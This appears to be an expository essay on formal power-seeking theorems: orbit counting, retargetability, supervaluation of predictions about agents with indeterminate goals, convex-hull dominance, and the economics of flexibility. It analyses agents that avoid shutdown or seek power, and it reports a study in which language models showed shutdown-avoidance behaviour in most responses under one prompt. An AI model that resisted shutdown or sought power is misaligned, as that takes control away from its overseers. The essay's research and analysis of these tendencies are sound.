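Turner and Tadepalli argue that the ratio is very large because scores, inventories and rooms combine in so many ways, though they don't count the screens. If the ratio were 1,000, leaving would be at least as likely as staying for 1,000/1,001 of every orbit. Rounding down can matter when the ratio is small, since 1.9 gives only n = 1. They conjecture a version for fractional ratios.

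The bound also changes with the class of reward functions. People seldom assign a separate number to every possible screen, and a more realistic reward function might give a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch and amulet that the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's value can be swapped with the value of any of these three items, so n = 3. The guaranteed majority for the same game therefore falls from nearly all of each orbit to three quarters.

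This is only a lower bound, and the actual majority can be much larger. Turner and Tadepalli note that a player who explores further can finish with both a sword and a key. If every item has positive value, having both is better than having the key alone, whatever the exact values are. A maximizer would then leave the first room under every such reward function. Counting permutations doesn't reveal this agreement, which arises because all these functions assign positive value to an extra item.

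Whether most reward functions favour an action also depends on whether the permutations rearrange the rewards for actions or for their consequences. At the start of the game, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every move except "down" leads to death. If the reward depends only on this first move, at most a fifth of the untied functions in any orbit favour "down". But if the reward depends on where the player eventually ends up, most reward functions favour "down", just as most favour survival in Pac-Man.

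### Learning algorithms

The results also apply to some agents that must learn which choice is best. Turner and Tadepalli consider an algorithm that tries opening moves 100 times. It explores with probability ε and otherwise repeats the best move it has found, then settles on the move with the highest estimated reward. The chance that it never tries the best move is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 8% when ε = 0.1. Exchanging the reward for "down" with the reward for any other move therefore nearly always changes what the algorithm learns to do. It is four-fold retargetable even though it sometimes settles on the wrong move.

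A weaker algorithm may not be retargetable at all. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge because it never reached the first key. Suppose the rewards are for items, as above. DQN never collects an item, so it always receives zero reward. Rearranging the items' values therefore can't change what it learns or get it out of the first room. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that records promising places and returns to them, explores much more of the game, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much more retargetable.

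They conjecture from this contrast that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. A useful algorithm can train an agent for many tasks, so changing the reward should change the outcome. For example, almost any algorithm can learn to stay put if the only reward is for the starting position, but only a very capable one can also learn to finish the game when that reward moves to the final screen. On this view, the agents of 2022 seemed harmless because they couldn't learn such long sequences of actions, and more capable training would produce agents that tend to seek power.

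This is speculation, as Turner and Tadepalli say. It assumes that different reward functions would train different internal goals into the agent, which the theorem doesn't establish. An algorithm also needs to be retargetable towards outcomes that require power, and being good at many tasks doesn't guarantee that these outcomes contain copies of the others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the n-fold bound to goals that fit an agent's training, but only under several simplifying assumptions.

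More recent evidence on whether more capable systems are easier to redirect is mixed. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested Qwen3 language models on 76 scenarios designed to elicit behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. One short addition to the prompt encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and another told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The larger instruction-tuned model showed such behaviour in 82% of responses with the first addition and 3% with the second.

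That gap of 79 percentage points compares with 68 for a smaller model of the same type. But among the versions built for longer reasoning, the gap was 69 points for the larger model and 72 for the smaller one, and among the base models, which had no instruction tuning, the gaps were 35 and 42. So greater size didn't consistently make the models easier to redirect. Hoscilowicz changed prompts rather than rewards, so the experiment is only a loose test of the conjecture.

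### Agents that ignore their goals

In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN behaves like an agent that Turner and Tadepalli call stubborn. In the Pac-Man example, the stubborn chooser dies whatever its utility function. All six utility functions are dissenting parameters, and no permutation changes the choice, so the chooser isn't retargetable.

An agent that picks one of the three endings at random also ignores the reward functions, so it survives with probability 2/3 under all six. It still counts as retargetable, because the definition only requires that permutations reverse the choice for dissenting parameters, and this agent has none. Choosing an ending at random is also different from pressing buttons at random, because the agent must be able to reach whatever ending it picks.

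For both agents, some predictions hold under every utility function. The random chooser is more likely to survive than to die, and the stubborn chooser will die. These predictions hold even though death is the best ending under (10, 5, 0) and the worst under (0, 5, 10). They follow from how the agents choose, so an observer could make them without knowing anything about goals.

The parameter doesn't have to represent a goal. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent whose only input is a whole number from 1 to 6, and which dies if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves it, so the agent is five-fold retargetable and survives under five of the six possible parameter values.

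Consistent behaviour across parameters therefore doesn't show that the admissible goals agree. The supervaluation test depends on what is optimal under each admissible goal, which can't be inferred from the random chooser's behaviour, because its chance of survival would still be two-thirds if every admissible goal ranked death highest.

For an agent that does act on its goal, the n-fold theorem improves on the guarantee of a bare majority. Turner writes in the 2022 dissertation that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. More exactly, the guaranteed proportion rises. With two copies of the smaller set, at most a third of the untied parameters in an orbit can favor the smaller set, and with a thousand copies, at most one in 1,001 can. This limit shrinks as the number of copies grows, but no finite number brings it to zero.

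## Why a majority of reward functions is not unanimity

Suppose an agent chooses between a small set of options A, such as shutting down, and a larger set B. The prediction "the agent takes an option in B" is not supertrue if two things hold:

- Some option in A is uniquely best under a reward function R.
- R is admissible.

An agent choosing optimally under R would take an option in A, however many other functions favour B.

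### A function that favours the smaller set

Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if some reward function makes it uniquely best at some discount rate. So if A contains a non-dominated option, the function R exists. In the two-room environment, R can be a function that rewards only shutdown.

Thorstad gives a less extreme example. The reward is 3 for shutdown, 2 for each corner of the left room, 1 for each corner of the right room, and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth 27, going left 16.2 and going right 8.1. Under this reward function, staying on in either room has positive value, but shutting down has more.

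If a reward function strictly favours shutdown, so does every reward function close enough to it. In a proof about decision trees, Tarsney points out that if one option leads another by δ, it stays ahead when the utility of every outcome changes by less than δ/2. By the same reasoning, if only the long-run average reward matters, shutdown leads by 1 under Thorstad's rewards and stays best when every reward changes by less than half a point.

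### Whether the function is admissible

Non-domination guarantees only that R exists among all possible assignments of numbers to states, which is a very permissive standard. When someone says "keep the garden tidy", it is not obvious that they could mean that the only thing of value is the agent being switched off. If no function that favours A is an acceptable reading of the agent's goal, the argument fails, and "the agent takes an option in B" may be supertrue after all.

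But excluding these functions also removes the symmetry that makes the majority theorems informative. Suppose the agent can choose any outcome, and an admissible utility function has a single best outcome b, which lies in B. Let a be an outcome in A. Swapping the utilities of a and b makes a the single best outcome. If every permutation of an admissible function is also admissible, the swapped function is a dissenting goal.

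The assumption that lets one count the whole orbit as admissible also guarantees that some admissible reward functions are exceptions to the majority. Swapping the two rooms a second time turns each right-favouring function that the first swap produced back into one that favours left.

The n-fold theorem of Turner and Tadepalli requires the permuted versions of every dissenting function to stay inside the set under consideration. If the set contains no dissenting functions, this condition holds trivially, and the theorem guarantees only that the number of functions favouring B is at least n times zero, which is zero. All the admissible functions may well favour B in that case, but because of whatever excluded the dissenting functions, not because of the theorem.

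### The size of the minority

If the agent can bring about any single outcome in A or B with certainty, and no two outcomes have the same utility, we can calculate exactly how much of an orbit favours each set. Let |A| and |B| be the numbers of outcomes in the two sets, and let N = |A| + |B|.

There are N! ways to assign the N utilities to the outcomes, so the orbit has N! members. The agent picks the outcome with the highest utility. To count the functions that favour one particular outcome, give it the highest utility and arrange the other N − 1 utilities in any order. There are (N − 1)! ways to do this. Since B contains |B| outcomes,

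share of the orbit favouring B = |B| × (N − 1)! / N! = |B| / (|A| + |B|).

| Outcomes in A | Outcomes in B | Share favouring B | Share favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 51 | 51/53, or about 0.962 | 2/53, or about 0.038 |
| 1 | 500 | 500/501, or about 0.998 | 1/501, or about 0.002 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

The first row is the Pac-Man case. The second row comes from *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a blog post that announced an early version of the n-fold theorem. The theorem rounds the ratio down to 25, so it guarantees only 25/26 of the orbit, or about 0.9615. The exact share is about 0.9623.

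A 2023 note at the top of the post calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. Neither complaint applies to the supervaluation test, which uses functions that do represent goals and concerns what is optimal under them. Both complaints still matter for predicting what a trained system will do.

The share favouring B can get arbitrarily close to 1, but it equals 1 only if A is empty. Even in the last row, 999,999! functions in the orbit favour the one outcome in A. That number has more than five million digits. If the whole orbit is admissible, "the agent takes an outcome in B" is indeterminate, just as it is when B has two outcomes and A has one.

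The formula doesn't apply directly when the agent can't reach every state or can't stay in the state it prefers. In the two-room environment, there are 1,680 ways to arrange Thorstad's eight rewards. If only the long-run average reward matters, shutting down is uniquely best in 321 of them, or about 19%. These are all 210 arrangements that give shutdown the reward of 3, 108 of those that give it a 2, and three of those that give it a 1.

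Gambles can make the minority much larger. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes o₁, o₂ and o₃ probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down leads to a choice between two gambles, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Exchanging o₁ and o₂ turns the upper gamble into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a copy of the upper gamble plus a second gamble. But o₃ has the same probability in all three gambles, so an agent goes up if it values o₁ more than o₂, and down if it values o₂ more. When the utilities are distinct, every orbit therefore splits evenly.

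Another of Tarsney's examples compares a free choice between two outcomes with a coin toss between two others. With four distinct utilities, the toss is always better if its outcomes have the two highest, which happens in a sixth of the orbit. In the remaining cases, whether it is better depends on the sizes of the utilities. The toss is better in only a sixth of the orbit when the utilities are 10, 9, 1 and 0, but in half of it when they are 10, 2, 1 and 0, because any toss that might yield the 10 is then better than a guaranteed 2.

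### Several outcomes tied for best

A full orbit always contains functions favouring A unless the outcomes tied for the highest utility outnumber the members of A. In that case the tied outcomes can't all fit in A, so at least one of them lies in B however one permutes the utilities.

For example, let Pac-Man's three endings have utilities 1, 1 and 0. The orbit now has only three members, because swapping the two 1s changes nothing. In the order death, cherry, apple, they are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Under each of them, some way of surviving is optimal, so "surviving is optimal" is supertrue if these are the admissible functions.

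"Pac-Man survives" is still not supertrue. Under the first two reward functions, death is just as good as the better fruit, so an agent with either one could die without making a mistake.

More generally, if m outcomes tie for best, only outcomes in A are optimal for a share of the orbit equal to

C(|A|, m) / C(N, m),

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m outcomes from N. The numerator is zero whenever m is greater than |A|. The next table shows what happens with two outcomes in A and four in B.

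| Outcomes tied for best | Best outcomes only in A | Best outcomes only in B | Best outcomes in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/15 | 10/15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/15 | 6/15 | 8/15 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/15 | 12/15 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/15 | 14/15 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 15/15 |

With three or more ties, no function in the orbit favours A. But the share that strictly favours B also falls, and with five ties every function is indifferent between the sets. When the agent chooses freely, the functions in an orbit can never all strictly favour B if A has any members, because some permutation gives one of those members the highest utility.

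The exception also disappears if the tied utilities differ even slightly. If the utilities are 1, 0.99 and 0, death is uniquely best under two of the six functions, just as with 10, 5 and 0. The ordinary formula therefore covers an agent that finds two endings almost equally good, even though the agent would lose very little by choosing the slightly worse one.

### What holds whichever goal is taken

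The majority theorems do support one kind of supertruth. The sentence "most permutations of this goal favour survival" is true of the Pac-Man function (0, 5, 10), under which the apple is best. It is also true of (10, 5, 0), under which death is best, because both functions have the same six permutations. If the theorem applies to every admissible goal, the sentence is true under every one and is therefore supertrue.

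But this doesn't make "the agent survives" supertrue. The difference is easier to see with the two claims side by side:

*For every admissible goal R, most permutations of R favour B.*

*For every admissible goal R, R favours B.*

Only a result that holds for every admissible reward function supports an unqualified prediction about what an optimal agent will do. A result about most reward functions can be true even if the agent's own is an exception, just as most tickets in a hundred-ticket raffle with one prize lose even if yours wins.

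Thorstad makes a similar complaint about agents with definite goals, and calls facts about permuted goals "motivationally inert". Swapping the rewards for shutdown (3) and a corner of the right room (1) produces a reward function that favours going right. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and a corner of the left room (2) can produce one that favours going left. Neither swap affects the original agent, which shuts down because that maximizes its own rewards. Thorstad suggests that the theorems must be meant to be about other agents that someone might have built instead.

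If an agent has no single definite goal and the permuted reward functions are admissible, each of them is an acceptable way of making the agent's goal precise, and so bears on what the agent will do. But this includes the functions that favour shutdown, so the permuted functions are still not unanimous.

### Combining predictions

If two predictions are both supertrue, meaning that each holds under every admissible reward function, then their conjunction is also supertrue.

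Claims that each hold for a majority of reward functions may not hold together, unlike claims that hold for every reward function. Suppose an agent can freely choose one of three outcomes, x, y and z, with distinct utilities. "It does not end up in x" holds for two thirds of the orbit, and so do the same claims about y and z. But all three can't be true together, because the agent has to end up in one of the outcomes. The shutdown corollary of Turner and colleagues likewise applies to each permanent state separately. An optimal agent tends not to settle in any particular permanent state, but it does settle in one of them or cycle among several states.

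Larger majorities don't remove the problem. With a million outcomes, each prediction of the form "it does not end up in x" holds for 0.999999 of the orbit, but the million predictions still can't all be true. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. Under the supervaluation test, each of these predictions is indeterminate if the whole orbit is admissible. Only "it ends up in one of the million" is supertrue, which avoids the contradiction but gives a forecaster very little information.

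A few predictions that each hold for a very large majority of an orbit also hold jointly for a large majority of it. If each of k predictions fails for at most a share q of the orbit, they all hold together for at least 1 − kq of it. For example, ten predictions that each hold for 0.999999 of the orbit hold together for at least 0.99999. The guarantee disappears only when kq reaches 1, as with three predictions that each fail for a third of the orbit.

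Different predictions may also fail for the same few reward functions. *The More Power At Stake* considers an environment in which staying alive is strictly optimal for 99.99% of the variants of an objective. Under those variants, the death states are worse than what the agent could otherwise attain, so the same variants favour avoiding death in one situation after another. The majority for which every prediction holds therefore needn't shrink as more situations are added.

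Comparisons raise a related problem. If every admissible goal ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then every one ranks x at least as high as z. Majorities can instead go round in a circle. Suppose there are three admissible goals, which rank the outcomes x, y, z in the orders

- x, then y, then z
- y, then z, then x
- z, then x, then y.

Among three reward functions, two can rank x above y, two y above z, and two z above x. Turner and Tadepalli prove what they call limited transitivity. If f₁ is at least as high as f₂ for most parameters, one can replace f₁ with any quantity that is at least as high under *every* parameter, or f₂ with any that is at least as low under every parameter, and the majority remains. Replacing either with a quantity that is higher or lower only for most parameters may not preserve the majority.

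### Adding goals to the admissible set

People may disagree about which goals are admissible, and adding a goal can change a prediction's status. A supertrue prediction can become indeterminate, as "it mows or rakes" did with the fourth garden function. It cannot become superfalse, because it still holds under the original goals. An indeterminate prediction cannot become supertrue, because it still fails under at least one of the original goals.

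A majority can reverse without changing a prediction's status under the supervaluation test. Suppose only (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) are admissible for Pac-Man. Death is best under both, so "Pac-Man dies" is supertrue. Adding (5, 10, 0) makes the prediction indeterminate, though death is still best under two of the three functions. Adding the other three functions in the orbit produces a majority of four to two for survival, but the prediction remains indeterminate.

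Unanimity is therefore more useful than a majority to a forecaster who is unsure exactly which reward functions are admissible. A prediction that holds under every reward function in a large set also holds under every one in any smaller set within it, so the forecaster only needs a set large enough to include all the admissible functions, provided there is at least one. A majority in the larger set may not carry over to the smaller one. Even if 999,999 out of every million functions in an orbit favour B, the few that are acceptable readings of an instruction might all be among the rest.

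The disadvantage of requiring unanimity is that adding a single questionable reward function can stop a prediction from being supertrue, meaning true under every admissible reward function. Adding one eccentric reward function to a million ordinary ones barely changes the share for which the prediction holds, but someone who relies on unanimity has to decide whether that function is admissible.

### Weights and labels

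A claim about most goals requires a way to measure how many there are. Turner and colleagues count the members of each orbit equally. This allows comparisons between functions in the same orbit, but it provides no way to compare one orbit with another.

Tarsney gives an example in which this second comparison decides the result. With four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice, and then a random draw gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. The other option lets it boost an outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The best expected utilities are as follows:

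| Utilities of the four outcomes | Eliminate one | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| three 1s and one 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| one 1 and three 0s | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Every function in the first orbit favours eliminating an outcome, while every function in the second favours boosting one. Tarsney describes an agent with a function from the first orbit as easy to please, since it mainly needs protection from a bad result, and one with a function from the second as hard to please. Whether most agents would eliminate or boost depends on how common each kind is, which treating the outcomes symmetrically doesn't determine. If both kinds of function are admissible, "the agent eliminates an outcome" is indeterminate, however the two kinds are weighted.

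Even a prediction that holds with probability 1 can fail under some admissible reward function. Tarsney calls an instrumental goal absolutely convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals pursues it with probability 1. The definition gives probability zero to functions that assign the same utility to every outcome, on the grounds that a system with such a function has no real goals. That seems reasonable, but under the supervaluation test one has to exclude these functions from the admissible set explicitly. If even one is admissible, no prediction that the agent strictly prefers one option is supertrue, because the agent might be indifferent.

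Majorities depend on how finely one divides up the outcomes, as with Pac-Man's "game over" screen. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state might represent a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering either room.

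The majority can change when several outcomes replace one. If an agent can freely choose between shutdown and three other final outcomes, shutdown is optimal for a quarter of the reward functions in each orbit with distinct utilities. If nine Dreamland states replace shutdown, a Dreamland state is optimal for three quarters of the reward functions in each such orbit.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could deal with the danger by offering them Dreamland. If they would instead see that its states are all much alike and value them about equally, then it was a mistake to count the states separately, and perhaps also to infer much from shutdown being only one state. The second answer is more plausible for an agent that cares about the garden and has no interest in sheep.

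If every admissible goal assigns each Dreamland state the value it previously assigned to shutdown, splitting that one state into nine leaves the best option unchanged under every goal, so the supervaluation test gives the same result for both descriptions. If some admissible goals assign different values to the nine states, the new description includes a difference that matters to the agent, and this may change the prediction.

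## When every utility function favours more options

An orbit contains goals that favour the smaller set of outcomes because some permutation moves the highest utility onto an outcome in that set. A result that holds under every goal must therefore compare an agent's options without relabelling any outcomes. If an agent that chooses L can still do everything it could have done after choosing M, then L is at least as good as M whatever the agent wants. A theorem about convex sets gives the necessary and sufficient condition for L to be at least as good under every goal, which is slightly weaker.

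### Mixtures and the convex hull

A lottery gives each final outcome a probability. Let L and M be the sets of lotteries that an agent can bring about after two different choices, and let each set be worth as much as its best lottery. A mixture of two lotteries, such as tossing a coin to decide which one to take, is also a lottery. The convex hull of L contains every mixture of lotteries from L, along with the lotteries in L themselves. The condition is then:

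*The best lottery in L is at least as good as the best lottery in M under every utility function if and only if every lottery in M lies in the convex hull of L.*

With three outcomes a, b and c, each lottery corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner is the lottery that gives one outcome with certainty, and a point's distance from the side opposite a corner is proportional to the probability of that corner's outcome. If a rubber band were stretched around the lotteries in L, the hull of L would be the band and everything inside it.

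Suppose L contains the lotteries (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), where the entries are the probabilities of a, b and c. Its hull is a smaller triangle inside the large one, containing all the lotteries that give every outcome a probability of at least 0.1. If a rival lottery is in this smaller triangle, L is at least as good as the rival under every utility function. Otherwise, some utility function favours the rival.

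One direction of the proof is short. The expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. For the other direction, suppose that a lottery m in M lies outside the hull. Let n be the point of the hull closest to m, and define a utility function by

u = m − n,

so that the utility of each outcome is its probability under m minus its probability under n. No point in the hull has a higher expected utility than n. If some point did, moving a little way from n towards it would bring us closer to m, and n would not be the closest point. But m has a higher expected utility than n, by the square of the distance between them. So u strictly favours m over everything in L. The course notes *Convex Separation Theorems* use the same closest-point argument. A closest point always exists when L is finite, and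 also when L is infinite but compact (closed and bounded), because, as *Basic Properties of Convex Sets* shows, its hull is then compact too.

In the example, the rival lottery (0.6, 0.4, 0) lies outside the hull, and the closest point in the hull is (0.55, 0.35, 0.1). Subtracting this point from the rival lottery gives (0.05, 0.05, −0.1). Used as utilities, these numbers rank lotteries in the same way as 1, 1 and 0. An agent with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 only wants to avoid c, and it gets 1 from the rival lottery and at most 0.9 from L.

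The number of lotteries in each set makes no difference. If M contains a single lottery outside the hull, some utility function favours M even if L contains a million lotteries.

### Ties at the edge

A lottery on the edge of the hull can tie with L. For example, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is a mixture of the first two lotteries in L. An agent with utilities 1, 1 and 0 gets an expected utility of 0.9 either way, so it might choose either. It is therefore supertrue that choosing L is optimal, but not that the agent chooses L.

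Now compare L with the even lottery (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which lies in the middle of the small triangle. The best lottery in L gives the agent's favourite outcome 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, so L is better by

0.7 × (highest utility − average utility).

The difference is positive unless all three utilities are equal. In general, L is strictly better than M under every non-constant utility function if and only if M lies in the interior of the hull (inside it and not on its edge). If some lottery in M were on the edge, one could draw a line through it with the whole hull on one side. A utility function that increases towards the other side would then rank nothing in L above that lottery. Points on the edge of the large triangle are never interior, even when L contains every lottery.

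When the even lottery is in the interior, L can also carry some risk and still be favoured. Suppose that choosing L carries a 25% risk of ending up with c before the agent can pick a lottery. The agent can then reduce the probability of c only to 0.325, but this is still below 1/3, so the even lottery remains in the interior and every non-constant function still favours L. At a 30% risk the minimum is 0.37, and an agent that only wants to avoid c prefers the even lottery. For the lottery on the edge, any risk of c, however small, makes the same agent prefer that lottery to L.

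### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney uses this geometry to define power. The agents in Tarsney's decision trees can randomize, so the set of lotteries available at any point contains all its mixtures and is therefore convex. One such set, L, is at least as good as another, M, under every utility function exactly when L includes M. Inclusion is the first of four relations that each define a sense in which L confers more power than M.

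Tarsney then asks how likely a "random agent", which has a randomly generated utility function and breaks ties at random, is to choose L. A relation is weakly convergent if this agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the more powerful option with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every probability distribution over utility functions that is symmetric across outcomes, assigns positive probability to every region of utility functions, and assigns zero probability to the constant ones.

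| L has more power than M because | Convergence | Under every utility function |
|---|---|---|
| L includes M and something else (inclusion) | strict, not absolute | L is at least as good |
| M lies in the interior of L (interiority) | absolute | L is better, unless the function is constant |
| L includes a relabelled copy of M and something else | weak, not strict | no agreement guaranteed |
| a relabelled copy of M lies in the interior of L | strict, not absolute | no agreement guaranteed |

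Propositions 1 to 4 each establish one row of the middle column. For inclusion, some lottery in L lies outside M, so by the separation argument some utility function strictly favours L. All functions close enough to it do too, and this set of functions has positive probability. Under the remaining functions L is at worst tied, so the random agent is more likely to choose L. The probability need not be 1, because M may contain the best lottery for many functions. Interiority removes those ties, because whatever lottery in M the agent likes best, L contains another that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

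The relabelled relations rely on symmetry, as the orbit-counting theorems do. A random agent is as likely to prefer M to its relabelled copy as the copy to M, and adding options to the copy can't make it less attractive. But the extra options may not make the agent more likely to prefer the copy, as in Tarsney's choice between gambles on o₁, o₂ and o₃, where every orbit with distinct utilities splits evenly.

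If the copy of M lies in the interior of L, the split is no longer even. Tarsney finds a non-constant function under which M and its copy tie. L is then strictly better than both, because it contains a lottery slightly better than the best one in the copy. A slight change to the function can make M better than its copy while keeping L better than M. Such functions have positive probability, so L has more than half the support overall.

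To show that this last relation isn't absolutely convergent, Tarsney compares a free choice between two outcomes with a coin toss between two others. The example doesn't quite fit the definition, because the free choice covers only a line segment, which has no interior among the lotteries over four outcomes. An example with three outcomes does fit. Let L be a tiny triangle around (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and let M contain only (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Swapping a and b puts M in the middle of L. An agent that values only a still chooses M, because the probability of a is 0.8 under M and about 0.1 under L.

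Inclusion and the last relation therefore have the same grade of convergence, even though no utility function is an exception to the first and some may be exceptions to the second. Tarsney's grades are suitable when the goal is unknown, but the right-hand column matters more when the goal is indeterminate.

### Pairs that no measure of power can rank

Many pairs of options stand in none of the four relations. Assigning each position a number that measures its power cannot fill these gaps. Proposition 5 shows that no ranking that covers every pair of positions is both weakly convergent for all pairs and strictly convergent whenever it ranks one position above another.

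The proof generalizes Tarsney's choice between eliminating one of four outcomes and boosting one. The easily pleased agent eliminates (expected utility 1 against 5/6), and the one that is hard to please boosts (1/2 against 1/3). A symmetric distribution can put nearly all its weight on utility functions close to the first agent's, in which case a random agent almost certainly eliminates an outcome, or on functions close to the second's, in which case it almost certainly boosts one.

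The convex hull shows why neither option dominates. Every mixture of the lotteries available by boosting gives each outcome at least 1/6, but eliminating an outcome gives it 0. Every mixture of the lotteries available by eliminating gives each outcome at most 1/3, but boosting gives one outcome 1/2. So each set contains lotteries outside the hull of the other, and each has dissenting functions. For any four utilities, the difference is

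value of boosting − value of eliminating = (highest + lowest − the two in the middle) / 6.

With two outcomes worth 1 and two worth 0, the options tie at 2/3.

Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, which is the highest probability with which the agent can bring about some outcome in a given set, averaged over all sets of outcomes. For four outcomes, this average is 31/48 for both eliminating and boosting. The two options are therefore equally powerful by this measure, but a random agent may be nearly certain to choose one of them.

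### Free information and absolute power

Some familiar instrumental goals, most clearly gaining information, do enlarge the set of lotteries without removing any. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and an agent can bet on heads or tails. Without looking, it has an even chance of winning whichever way it bets. If it looks first, it can win for certain, lose for certain or mix the two in any proportion, including the even chance it had before. An agent will therefore look whether it wants to win or lose, and only one that doesn't care about the result is indifferent to looking.

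Tarsney gives a general argument that free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent. The agent can still do anything it could have done without the information, by planning to take the same action whatever it learns. I. J. Good proved much the same result in 1966, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. The information must really be free, and the outcomes must not include whether the agent looked.

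Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can reach every corner of the triangle, so the hull contains every lottery. Absolute power is therefore at least as good as any alternative under every utility function, and strictly better under every non-constant one if every outcome still has some chance of occurring under the alternative. But an agent that can already get its favourite outcome for certain gains nothing from absolute power.

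Near-absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. If the agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.99 and the other two 0.005 each, the convex hull of its options excludes only the lotteries that give some outcome a probability below 0.005.

Suppose an agent can either accept an even lottery over n outcomes or seek absolute power, which would let it choose the outcome. Seeking power carries a probability p of ending up with the worst outcome instead. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest accepts any p below 1 − 1/n. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome accepts p only below 1/n, because the even lottery already gives it nearly everything it wants. Agents with any non-constant utility function would therefore all take the risk only when p is below 1/n, which is a third with three outcomes and one in a thousand with a thousand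 outcomes. Tarsney makes a related point without the figures, that absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

### Flexible menus

Economists studied the value of open options long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a set of options now and an item from the set later. The person likes every set at least as much as any of its subsets, and may like two sets combined strictly more than either alone. Kreps shows that, under weak conditions, such a person acts as if unsure of their own future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, write one version of the result as

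value of a menu = the sum, over possible future tastes, of the utility of the best item under each taste.

They also extend it to menus of lotteries. Their weakest set of axioms includes indifference between a menu and its convex hull, so a person gains nothing from being allowed to randomize over the menu.

Summing utilities across possible tastes creates a strict preference for flexibility that the separate tastes do not have. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a graduate called Jill who may turn out to prefer either teaching or civil engineering. If the preferred career has a utility of 1 and the other 0, then by Kreps's formula having both careers open is worth 2 and having only one is worth 1. But under either taste alone, having both open is worth the same as having only the preferred one. Keeping both open is therefore never worse than committing to one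 career under either taste, but it is strictly better than only one of the two commitments.

Foster ranks menus by unanimity instead of adding. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every preference the person might have, its best item is at least as good as the other's best item. If only one preference is possible, this ranks menus by their best item. If every preference ordering is possible, the ranking reduces to set inclusion. The convex-hull condition also reduces to set inclusion when the menus contain only outcomes that are certain, because no corner of the triangle is a mixture of other corners.

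Between these extremes, partial agreement among the possible preferences can make it possible to rank two menus even when neither contains the other. In one of Foster's examples, based on Amartya Sen's, the person's possible preferences all place three good items above three bad ones but otherwise vary in every possible way. A menu with any good item then offers more effective freedom than a menu with only bad ones.

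One menu can beat another under every possible preference even if those preferences disagree about every pair of items. Foster imagines Kamala, a Bollywood fan who wants dance scenes and no fights on some nights, and fights and no dancing on others. She ranks four films in opposite orders on the two kinds of night. On either kind, a menu with the most dance-heavy film and the most fight-heavy one beats a menu with the two films in between.

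Sen proposed a stricter ranking, in which a single item from the better menu must be at least as good as everything on the other menu under every preference. No film meets this standard for Kamala. Foster explains that the choice between the rankings depends on timing, since Kamala can use the more varied menu only if she knows her mood before she picks the film. The supervaluation test treats an agent with an indeterminate goal as if it had the equivalent knowledge, because the test holds each admissible goal fixed through every later choice. But an agent that had to act while its goal remained unsettled might benefit less from keeping its options open.

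### When only some utility functions are admissible

Randomizing removes some of the difference between the two rankings. In Foster's example, the dance-heavy film is worth 5 on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, the fight-heavy film is worth −3 and 3, and one of the films in between is worth 0 on both. Neither the dance-heavy nor the fight-heavy film alone matches the film in between under both preferences, but choosing the dance-heavy film with probability 3/8 and the fight-heavy one with probability 5/8 does, because its expected utility is 0 on both kinds of night.

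The same thing is possible whenever the set of admissible utility functions is convex and compact. Convex means here that any weighted average of two admissible functions is also admissible. For such a set:

*L is at least as good as M under every admissible function if and only if, for each lottery m in M, some single mixture of lotteries from L is at least as good as m under every admissible function.*

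The proof treats the comparison as a game. A player picks a mixture from L, an opponent picks an admissible function u, and the player receives u(mixture) − u(m). If L is at least as good under every admissible function, the player can avoid a loss by choosing after seeing u. By the minimax theorem, the player can guarantee the same payoff when choosing first, provided both choose from convex, compact sets and the payoff is linear in each choice. So one mixture avoids a loss against every admissible function. If every utility function with values between 0 and 1 is admissible, that mixture must be m itself, which gives the convex-hull condition again.

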